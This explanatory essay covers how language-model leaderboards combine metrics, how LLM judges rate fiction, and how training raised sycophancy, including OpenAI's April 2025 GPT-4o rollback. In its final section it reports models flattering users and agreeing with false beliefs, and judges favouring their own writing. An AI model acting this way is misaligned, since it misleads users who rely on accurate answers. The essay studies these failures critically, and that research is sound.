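|---|---|---|---|---|
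| 1 | 40% | 100% | 70.0% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 69.0% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.2% |

A model wins a comparison when it is right and its rival is wrong. Model 1 is the most accurate but wins least often, because it does best on type 2, where its rivals are usually right too and most of its correct answers only tie. If each tie counts as half a win, the ranking matches accuracy again.

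### When the majority goes in a circle

Another way to combine rankings is majority voting, where model A ranks above model B if A is ahead on more metrics. No third model can affect that result. However, the results for different pairs may form a cycle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found many such contradictions in HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. The table shows three models' results on one of those subjects, Formal Logic. Lower is better for time and length.

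| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so there is no best model and no consistent ranking. The French mathematician Condorcet described the same pattern among voters in 1785. GPT-3.5's win over GPT-4 is also hard to take seriously, because it leads by only 0.08 seconds and 0.17 bytes and its accuracy is 25 points lower.

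Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched every set of three of their six metrics, across all the models with complete results, so the figure shows that cycles are easy to find by searching, but not that most rankings contain one. When they used only accuracy, time and length and tried 83 smaller sets of models on every subject, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 81% of cases.

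With only two metrics, such as accuracy and a preference rating, majority voting can't produce a cycle, but it isn't much use. When the metrics rank two models in opposite orders, the vote is a 1–1 tie. Majority voting therefore decides only the pairs in which one model is ahead on both metrics, and any weighted average would order those pairs the same way.

### When a weaker model reorders two others

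Mean win rate can't produce a circular ranking, because it gives each model a single number. It orders models the same way as the Borda count, which ranks them by their average place across the metrics. Its weakness is that adding or removing a third model can change the order of two others.

On High School World History, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average place on accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, although none of their scores had changed. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's rank on time by one place but left GPT-3.5's the same. Adding one model reversed the order of at least one pair among the original 15 in 44 of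 the 57 subjects.

A developer could exploit this. In the Formal Logic example, all three models have a mean win rate of 50%. If the developer of Qwen1.5 submitted a copy that was slightly worse on every metric, Qwen1.5 would rise to 67%, GPT-4 would rise to 56%, and GPT-3.5 would drop to 44%. Fleisig and colleagues showed a similar weakness in Arena's ratings, using copies of an unrelated model.

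*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) measured how often new entries change the order of earlier ones under different voting rules. The test used the 30 systems on the leaderboard of GLUE, an older set of language tests, starting with two random systems and adding the others one at a time. Under the Borda count, about 8 additions per run changed the order of earlier entries. Under the Copeland rule, which ranks a system by how many rivals it beats in majority votes minus how many it loses to, about 3 did. Under a plain average of scores, none did.

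The choice of rule also affects where humans rank against the systems. On GLUE, the human baseline ranked 15th by average score but second under two voting rules that give extra credit for high places, because humans had the best scores on several tasks. The claim that AI systems have overtaken humans on GLUE therefore depends partly on the choice to average.

Combining ranks still requires choosing weights. Rofin and colleagues compared 22 systems on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and found that 10 of them could each beat every other system in a majority vote under some choice of task weights. Choosing metrics also sets weights, since a tester who includes three versions of accuracy gives accuracy three votes.

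### Arrow's theorem

Other methods of combining rankings have similar difficulties. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more models and at least two metrics, no method can satisfy all of the following conditions.

| Condition | In benchmark terms | A method that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The method works for every possible combination of rankings | Majority voting, if the tester allows only combinations without cycles |
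| Social ordering | The result is a consistent ranking of all the models | Majority voting on any combination |
| Weak Pareto | A model that is ahead of another on every metric also ranks above it overall | Listing the models alphabetically |
| Non-dictatorship | No single metric always decides the order | Ranking by accuracy alone |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two models depends only on which of them is ahead on each metric | Mean win rate |

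The theorem doesn't apply to an average of scores, because the average uses the size of each lead as well as the ranking. If the conversion to a common scale is fixed, adding a third model can't change the order of the first two, but the tester has to choose how much a point on one metric counts relative to a point on another. Mean win rate appears to avoid that choice, but the relative weight of the metrics then depends on which other models are on the leaderboard.

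Arrow's theorem covers methods that have to work for every possible combination of rankings, but a real benchmark produces only some of them. Accuracy and speed, for example, often trade off in a regular way. As Gordienko and colleagues point out, the theorem therefore does not automatically apply to a given benchmark, and the tester has to check which combinations occur.

### Single-peaked rankings

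Cycles cannot occur if the metrics' rankings are single-peaked. This means that the models can be arranged along a single line so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the models on either side lower the further they are from it. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting then gives a consistent ranking, provided that the number of voters (here, metrics) is odd.

With three models, this amounts to testing whether at least one model never comes last. The Formal Logic results fail the test because GPT-4 is last on time, Qwen1.5 on length and GPT-3.5 on accuracy. The Human Aging results pass.

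| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-Preview | 85.7% | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4% | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2% | 0.380 | 1.013 |

GPT-4-0613 is never last, so it goes in the middle of the line. It wins the majority vote against each of the other two models, and GPT-3.5 comes second. This ranking is consistent, but it puts the most accurate model last, behind one that is 9 points less accurate, a tenth of a second faster and about a hundredth of a byte shorter. A tester who cares mainly about correct answers would have no reason to accept this ranking.

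Gordienko and colleagues tried 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. In 1,426 of them (40.9%), the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. The share was 99% when all the metrics were versions of accuracy, and 33% when they included time or length. The condition holds most often when the metrics measure nearly the same thing, which is when combining them matters least. None of the metrics was a preference rating, so the share could be quite different for a mixture of accuracy and votes.

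Majority voting often produces a consistent ranking even without single-peakedness. When it doesn't, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, they suggest shortlisting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. The tester can then choose from the shortlist by what matters for the application, such as accuracy. This seems more honest than forcing models that beat each other in a cycle into a single order.

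### ONEBench: one fit for marks, scores and votes

*ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio et al., 2025) ranks models on individual questions instead of whole tests. Its pool for language models combines questions from HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard with votes from Arena. A right-or-wrong mark puts every model that answered correctly above every model that didn't. A numeric score orders the models from highest to lowest, and a vote orders only the two models compared.

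Ghosh and colleagues then fit a Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the winner from all the models, then the runner-up from those that remain, and so on. If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the probability of the ranking A, B, C is

4/(4 + 2 + 1) × 2/(2 + 1) = 0.38

With two models, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry. To speed up the fit, Ghosh and colleagues break longer rankings into pairs.

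The fit assumes that results on different questions are independent and that the odds of A beating B on a question don't depend on which other models attempted it. A chain of comparisons must also connect all the models. The most doubtful assumption is that a single strength for each model explains both its correct answers and its popularity with voters. Strength varies even between topics. Ghosh and colleagues let users request a ranking for a topic such as neuroscience, and tried 40 topics with 1,000 questions each. The topic rankings had an average τ of 0.83 with the overall ranking, compared with 0.93 for rankings from 1,000 random questions.

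ONEBench doesn't state how much weight correctness marks should have relative to preference votes, but the number of comparisons from each source can determine it. If 100 models attempt a question and 50 get it right, the result orders 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of models, while a vote orders only one. If every pair counted equally in the fit, that one question would have the same weight as 2,500 votes.

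To test the method, Ghosh and colleagues compared its rankings with rankings by average score on four collections of tests.

| Collection | Plackett–Luce (τ) | Borda count (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| HELM | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| VHELM (images and text) | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| LMMs-Eval (images and text) | 0.64 | 0.08 |

Plackett–Luce did better than the Borda count on all four collections, especially the image ones, where the metrics vary more and more results are missing. Its rankings were about as good with 95% of the data removed. But at a τ of 0.64, 18% of the pairs are still in the opposite order.

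This test uses the average score as its standard, even though ONEBench is supposed to replace it. Ghosh and colleagues call this suboptimal but argue that no other standard exists for real data. The test also provides little evidence about merging correctness with preference, because none of the four collections consists of votes. A high τ on HELM therefore can't show what a model's strength means when half of the evidence for it comes from Arena.

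### What a ranking leaves out

Ranking models on a right-or-wrong question loses little information, since there are only two possible marks. Ranking them by numeric scores loses more, because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. As in the 91-task AA-Briefcase example, a model can come first through many narrow wins even though its average score is lower.

Ghosh and colleagues give two reasons to accept the loss. Rankings of models tend to stay the same when a test changes, even if all the scores shift, and pairwise measurements work better in practice. The first reason supports claims about which model is better, but not claims about how good a model is. For the second, they cite experiments by Shah and colleagues in which people compared distances more accurately than they estimated them. This is evidence about human judgment, and a program that checks answers against a key doesn't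 have the same difficulty with numbers, so it is a weak reason to discard the program's scores.

Like other relative measures, rankings can't show that every model is bad at a task. ONEBench can include a baseline that guesses at random and fix its strength at zero, so a positive strength means a model does better than guessing. But strength still doesn't measure what share of questions the model would get right.

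### One latent ability

Latent-ability models also give each AI model a single number, but they can keep the information about how many questions it got right. The simplest is the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question in place of the opponent. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the difficulties are known, a tester can estimate a new model's ability from its own answers, and adding another model doesn't change that estimate.

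Stanford CRFM fitted the Rasch model to 22 HELM datasets, covering 183 language models and more than 78,000 questions. Given two held-out answers, one correct and one incorrect, it rated the correct one as more likely to be right 83% of the time on average. On the Civil Comments dataset, its estimates of the language models' ability had a correlation of 0.99 with their average scores and ranked them in the same order. So the Rasch model adds little to a plain average when every language model answers the same questions. It is more useful when they answer different ones, because it accounts for how difficult each question is, and testers can save money by choosing the most informative questions for each language model.

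The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, also summarises each language model's capability in one number, with a confidence interval. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

Adding preference votes to a latent-ability model would require the further assumption that the ability to answer questions correctly also wins votes. Arena's votes and fact checks correlate only weakly, so a single ability could not predict both well. Anyone using such an index to measure correctness needs to know whether any of its component scores are based on preferences.

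## Creative writing tests: comparing texts that have no correct answer

Arena and Artificial Analysis could both check some answers for correctness. A short story has no correct version, so any score for it depends on someone's judgment. A tester can still collect enough judgments to give a model a precise-looking rating, and leaderboard sites list such ratings next to accuracy scores. But the tester can't find out whether a judge has good taste by collecting more judgments from the same judge.

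### How EQ-Bench rates stories

EQ-Bench is a family of tests of emotional intelligence and writing by the developer Samuel Paech. The Japanese guide *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?* ("What is Creative Writing v3?") quotes his documentation for the third version of the creative-writing test. The judge in the second version could no longer tell the best models apart, so for the third Paech chose prompts that expose weaknesses, asking for humour, romance, movement through a physical space, and unusual first-person narrators. Each model writes 96 pieces, three for each of 32 prompts.

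The judge is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4 in the version that the guide describes. It first marks each piece on its own against a rubric. These marks give the tested model a provisional rating, which the software uses to find opponents of similar strength, because close matches are more informative. In a Bradley–Terry model, the information from one comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first model wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one side wins 90% of the time, so the even match gives almost three times as much information.

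In each match, the judge compares two models' pieces for the same prompt on nine criteria. Some are close to factual, such as whether the piece follows the prompt and has a coherent plot. Others are matters of taste, such as whether it avoids clichés, "flowery verbosity" and gratuitous metaphor. The criteria penalize showy vocabulary and poetic excess partly because model judges tend to be impressed by both.

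The software cuts both pieces to 4,000 characters before the judge compares them. This stops a model from winning by writing more, but it also means that a good ending after the cut doesn't count. For each criterion, the judge also marks the size of the win with one to five plus signs. The software then calculates ratings with a version of Glicko, a chess rating system that tracks the uncertainty of each rating, and gives larger wins more weight. It repeats the matches and the calculation until the model's position is stable.

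The final step uses two anchors, DeepSeek-R1 at 1500 and the small model Ministral 3B at 200. Unlike the single anchor in AA-Briefcase, two anchors also stretch or shrink the gaps between ratings. If the anchors were 1,000 points apart before this step, every lead would grow by 30%. A published lead of 100 points would then equal 77 ordinary Elo points, which corresponds to a win rate of 61% rather than the 64% for an ordinary 100-point lead. The extra weight for large wins also changes the meaning of a point, so the usual Elo formula can't reliably convert these ratings into win rates.

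### What the rubric and the matches each add

Unlike ratings from matches, rubric marks can show that every model wrote badly. They can also show which criteria a model does badly on. But they are not fully absolute, because a stricter judge would give the same story a lower mark.

Matches separate strong models better than rubric marking does, according to the documentation for EQ-Bench 3, a related test of emotional intelligence that uses both methods. In that test, matches cost about $10 to $20 per model, compared with $1.50 for one round of rubric marking.

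In another fiction test, by Lech Mazur, each model wrote 500 short stories that had to include ten assigned elements, such as an object, a motivation and a tone. Seven language models originally scored every story from 0 to 10 using a 16-question rubric. According to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, the test now uses pairwise comparisons, and Epoch stopped updating its copy of the results because the new ratings cannot be combined with the old scores.

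LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3* shows what can happen when ratings and rubric marks are combined. It lists results from Paech's test, with Grok-4.1 Thinking first at "172190.0%" and a Qwen model third at 87.5%. The first number is a rating of 1721.9 that the site has turned into a percentage, and the second is probably a rubric mark, so the list does not show which of the two models writes better.

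### LitBench and human readers

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses human choices as its standard. Its stories come from Reddit, where people post fiction in response to shared prompts and other users vote for what they like. In each pair of stories, the one with more votes counts as better. The dataset has 43,827 pairs for training judges and 2,480 for testing them. Older posts have more time to collect votes, so *LitBench* uses pairs in which the more popular story was posted later, a method borrowed from an earlier Reddit dataset.

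Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the ready-made judges and agreed with the Reddit voters on 73% of the test pairs. Judge models that Fein and colleagues trained on the other pairs reached 78%. With 2,480 test pairs, the standard error of each figure is less than one percentage point, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. In an online study, the trained judges also agreed with people about new stories written by language models.

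Some of the remaining disagreements are not mistakes by the judges. A story can get votes because of a good joke or because many people happened to be online, and Reddit users may like different stories from other readers.

Surge AI built a newer leaderboard, Hemingway-bench, from more than 5,000 blind comparisons by expert writers. Surge reports that EQ-Bench agreed with the experts as little as 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. Surge says EQ-Bench's judge is Claude 3.7, the same model that reached 73% on LitBench.

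These results don't necessarily conflict. Stories by leading language models may be closer in quality than stories by Reddit users, and automatic metrics agree less with people on close pairs, as Deutsch and colleagues found for news summaries. Expert writers may also value different things from Reddit users. The words "as little as" suggest that 43% was the lowest of several figures, and Surge has a commercial interest in emphasising it. To interpret the figure, a reader would also need to know how often two experts agreed.

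### Checks that need no answer key

A tester can check a judge for some faults without knowing which story is better. In June 2026, selfhypnosis-ai's *Qwen3.5-4B-Creative-Writing-Judge* reported several such checks on a small judge model. The judge picked the text shown first 52.3% of the time and the longer text 53.4% of the time. Differences between the models that wrote the texts explained 68% of the variation in ratings on individual prompts, so the judge separated the models fairly consistently.

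These checks can expose a careless judge, but a judge that consistently applied a silly rule, such as always picking the story with fewer adverbs, could pass them. Its verdict wouldn't depend on the order of the stories, it might have no preference for length, and it would separate the models consistently if some used more adverbs than others.

A judge that picks the first and second text about equally often may still be influenced by their order, because order effects can cancel out. They show up only when the tester swaps the texts. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists an April test of 27 models in which even the best one changed 19.8% of its verdicts after the swap.

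Length is harder to interpret because extra detail can improve a scene, so a preference for longer texts may partly reflect real quality. The same caveat applies to Arena's style control. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into one part that reflects qualities such as correctness and consistency, and another that reflects how much information the response contains, which depends on length.

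Paech warns in the documentation that the creative-writing test does not control for a judge's preference for its own writing. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing measurements don't separate this bias from writing ability, since a judge may often pick its own stories because it is biased or because it writes well.

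In an example from the EQ-Bench 3 documentation, Mistral Medium 3 judges its own responses against those of Mistral Large and comes out ahead, by 83.7 to 76.8 on the rubric and by 1273 to 1127 in Elo. The agreement between the two metrics is weak evidence that Medium's responses were better, because both came from the same judge. A composite of the two would have the same weakness.

Testers can also compare a judge's scores with other leaderboards. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes Judgemark, a 2024 test in which judges scored writing from 19 models on 36 narrow criteria. The results include each judge's correlation with Arena. A high correlation is reassuring only if you trust Arena's voters to recognise good fiction.

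Testing whether the judge predicts new human choices is the most useful check, because it compares the judge with readers. But it supports claims only about readers like those who made the choices. A judge trained on Reddit votes could predict Reddit votes very well and still be a poor guide to what a literary magazine would publish.

### Why agreement is not validity

A panel of judges that agrees more can be less accurate, although many testers treat agreement as a sign of quality. Suppose five judges compare pairs of stories, and each has a 73% chance of picking the one most readers prefer. If their mistakes are independent, any two judges agree on 61% of pairs, and the majority picks the readers' favourite 87% of the time. If all five have identical tastes, they agree on every pair, but the majority is right only 73% of the time.

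Real panels fall somewhere between these extremes. In *PRIMEAPE*, the five best judges agreed more with one another than with people, as one would expect if they share some preferences that people don't. High agreement shows that replacing one judge with another would change few verdicts, but not that the verdicts match what readers want.

### Estimating reliability from the panel itself

Some recent methods try to identify the better judges using only their verdicts. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a number γ for each judge to the Bradley–Terry formula:

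P(judge k picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(k) · (s(A) − s(B))))

A judge with a large γ reliably picks the stronger model even when the gap is small, while one with γ near zero picks almost at random. In one panel of eight judges, estimates of γ ranged from 0.046 to 3.5. If two models' strengths differ by 0.5, the judge with the lowest γ picks the stronger model 51% of the time and the judge with the highest γ does so 85% of the time.

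A computer finds the strengths and γ values that together make all the verdicts most probable. A judge therefore gets a high γ when its verdicts fit the estimated ranking well. Xu, Tan and colleagues caution that γ is relative to this ranking and does not measure objective correctness.

*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula, but fits it to the probabilities that judges assign to each verdict. In a test on news summaries with eight small open models as judges, the average rank correlation with human scores was 0.45 for averaging the judges' probabilities, 0.49 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, and 0.51 for a fit that also estimated each judge's reliability. Most of the improvement therefore came from fitting a single ranking, and estimating reliability added only 0.02.

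The reliability estimates correlated at 0.72 with how well each judge agreed with people, and at 0.90 with how rarely its preferences formed a cycle. The method therefore mainly detects consistency. On this dataset, more consistent judges also tended to agree with people more, but a tester with no human judgments can't check whether that holds for fiction.

Xu, Tan and colleagues report a larger gain in a panel of two strong judges and six weak ones, where the rank correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.92. But they measured this correlation against a ranking that their own method produced from all the data, which favours that method. Their better evidence comes from early Arena conversations, where the ranking from ten model judges correlated at 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 when all the judges counted equally. However, the models being ranked ranged from GPT-4 to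 the much weaker LLaMA-13B, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

Both methods assume that all the judges are trying to recover the same ranking. Xu, Tan and colleagues also assume that the judges' errors are independent once the models' strengths and the judges' reliability are known, and that each judge is equally reliable on every kind of prompt. If several judges share a taste for sentimental endings, their errors are not independent, and the fitted ranking can reflect that taste as well as quality. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that no method can "distinguish a consistent biased majority from a correct minority" without ground truth.

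More data may make the result more misleading. In simulations by Xu, Tan and colleagues, a model that wrongly treated all judges as equally reliable gave biased ratings. As the number of comparisons grew, the confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong values and contained the true values less often.

### Error and difference in taste

Surge AI describes stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. A reader who misses this contradiction has made an error, unlike one who prefers ornate prose to plain prose.

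More votes reduce the effect of errors if the readers make them independently. They don't turn a difference in taste into a consensus. Suppose model A writes plainly and model B ornately, 60% of readers prefer plain prose, and every reader accidentally picks the wrong story 10% of the time. A's expected share of the votes is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%

With 100 votes, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is 0.5. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of 58%, which corresponds to a lead of 56 Elo points, but 40% of readers still prefer B.

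The same 58% could come from readers who all prefer plain prose but mistakenly pick the other story 42% of the time because they skim. One vote per reader can't distinguish this from a disagreement about taste, but asking the same readers again, with different stories that have the same contrast in style, can. If the readers disagree about taste, they choose the same style both times in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²). If they skim, the figure is only 51% (0.58² + 0.42²).

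Some methods for dealing with unreliable raters treat taste as error. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give each rater a quality q between 0 and 1. With probability q, the rater follows the ranking that all raters share, and otherwise the rater guesses:

P(rater picks A) = q · p + (1 − q) · 0.5

Here p is the Bradley–Terry probability that A wins. This is the Crowd-BT formula that Artificial Analysis uses, with η = (1 + q) / 2, except that η can't fall below 0.5. Two of the three researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of evaluation.

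If each reader in the example votes many times, those who prefer plain prose pick A 90% of the time, and those who prefer ornate prose pick A 10% of the time. When A is the stronger model, the formula can't give any rater less than a 50% chance of picking A. The best fit therefore sets q to zero for the second group, which treats their votes as guesses and ignores them. To explain the first group's choices, p must be at least 0.9, so A's lead grows from 56 Elo points to at least 382. The full Crowd-BT model would reverse the minority's votes and produce an equally large lead.

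This handles random clicking well but differences in taste poorly. A tester who wants to know what share of readers would choose A should report the 58%, or estimate separate ratings for readers with different preferences.

### What a creative-writing rating supports

Grok-4.1 Thinking's rating of 1721.9, as LLM Stats lists it, is 222 points above the DeepSeek-R1 anchor. It supports this claim:

"On EQ-Bench's 32 English prompts, the judge model usually prefers Grok-4.1 Thinking's pieces to DeepSeek-R1's when it reads up to 4,000 characters of each."

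It does not support this one:

"Grok-4.1 Thinking is a better creative writer than DeepSeek-R1."

The broader claim also covers novels, other languages and human readers. It includes variety, which is hard to judge from a single match. The essay *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* points out that existing benchmarks evaluate each output in isolation, so they don't penalise a model for repeatedly producing similar work. EQ-Bench publishes a separate count of repeated words and phrases, but a model could give all 96 pieces the same twist in different words. A judge that reads one pair at a time might reward that twist in every match, even though a person reading all 96 pieces would soon tire of it.

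## Tone: when users prefer the less accurate model

A chatbot's tone is harder to treat as a matter of taste than the style of a story, because a reply can please the user by agreeing with something false. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model affirms what the user believes, whether or not it is true, and some also use the word for flattery and excessive praise. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update for being too sycophantic, although users had liked it in tests.

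### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI trained its updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, the replies are scored on several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more common. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

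The total reward has the same weakness as a composite score. Adding a signal reduces the relative weight of the existing ones, even if nobody decides that correctness should count for less.

Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's general quality. One was an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's.

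| Evidence | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like the update |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in hands-on use | Some felt that it was slightly off |

None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few testers' impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

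In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and block launches over problems such as hallucination, deception or flaws in personality, even when A/B results look good.

OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees gave a somewhat different account to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but the warning sounds much more specific in the employees' account.

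Four employees also said that users of the new version were more likely to come back daily. This complicates the explanation about short-term feedback, since the update also did better on a measure of repeated use.

MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* cited commentators who suggested that a system prompt change may have caused the behaviour. OpenAI's explanation is mainly about training. The Sunday fix shows that OpenAI expected a prompt to reduce the flattery, which is weak evidence that a prompt caused it.

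Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives accuracy figures for the withdrawn version. The case is good evidence that users can prefer a more flattering model, but it doesn't show that the model got more test questions wrong.

### Training models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, measured accuracy directly. They fine-tuned five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, by training them further on 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT chats, containing 3,667 replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound warmer. The rewriting instructions, printed in the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, required GPT-4o to preserve all factual details while adding empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings.

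The original and warm models then answered 500 questions from each of TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine), plus 125 about disinformation. GPT-4o marked their free-text answers. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions. In some versions, for example, the user asks for the capital of France and says they think it is London. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals. The figures come from several regressions, so small differences between rows mean little.

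| What the user adds | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 points, and the press release by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) says "up to 30% less accurate". The averages are a better guide to the typical effect, because a figure near 30 can apply only to the worst-affected models and conditions.

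Common capability tests showed little of the damage. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K hardly changed, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. When the researchers asked for warmth in the system prompt instead of training for it, the losses were smaller and less consistent.

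### Is warmth to blame?

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the tone of the examples. To test for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained the three largest models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The resulting error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) instead used the original, unrewritten replies as the control. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the three models, calculated from the published scores.

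| Test | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Here the warm rewriting added almost nothing to the drop in accuracy. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to distribution shift, meaning that the training conversations were too unlike the test questions.

Their result seriously challenges the warmth explanation for small models, but it doesn't carry over easily to the larger ones. They used almost ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, and they ran TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice tests, which may hide the problem. However, a cold style might itself improve accuracy and so conceal damage from fine-tuning in the earlier control. Training the larger models on original, warm and cold replies, then giving them the same free-text questions, would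 do much to settle the dispute.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues supports the warmth explanation more than their title suggests. They chose 4,803 training prompts that resembled the test tasks and had GPT-4o write two sets of replies. One set was always warm. In the other, the tone depended on the subject. For example, it was direct for mathematics, firm for prompts that invite sycophancy and warm for emotional support.

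The always-warm models stayed within 3 points of their original accuracy on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA. But on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true, their honesty scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points. With the varied tone, one model's score rose by 20 points and the other two fell by 8 and 6, so all three scored higher than they did with constant warmth. MASK had only 125 questions, so the smaller drops are uncertain, and the firm replies may have differed from the warm ones in content as well as tone.

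### How a small preference grows in training

Approval and accuracy can rise together across models of very different ability, but training one model for approval can change its replies without making it more capable.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases a model's agreement with false beliefs. RLHF fits a reward to people's comparisons of replies, often with the Bradley–Terry formula, and then trains the model to earn more of that reward. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how strongly training favours higher rewards, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

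Suppose a user states something false, and a share p of the model's possible replies agree with it. If every agreeing reply earns d more reward than every correcting one, the share after training is

p · e^(βd) / (p · e^(βd) + 1 − p)

If raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time, d is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A model that agreed in 20% of its replies before training would agree in 27% after training with β = 1, and in 65% with β = 5. If raters chose the correcting reply 60% of the time instead, the same training would reduce agreement to 14% with β = 1 and 3% with β = 5.

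To test whether real reward models favour agreement or correction, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When the researchers then chose the highest-scoring of several new replies, increasing the number of candidates made sycophantic agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

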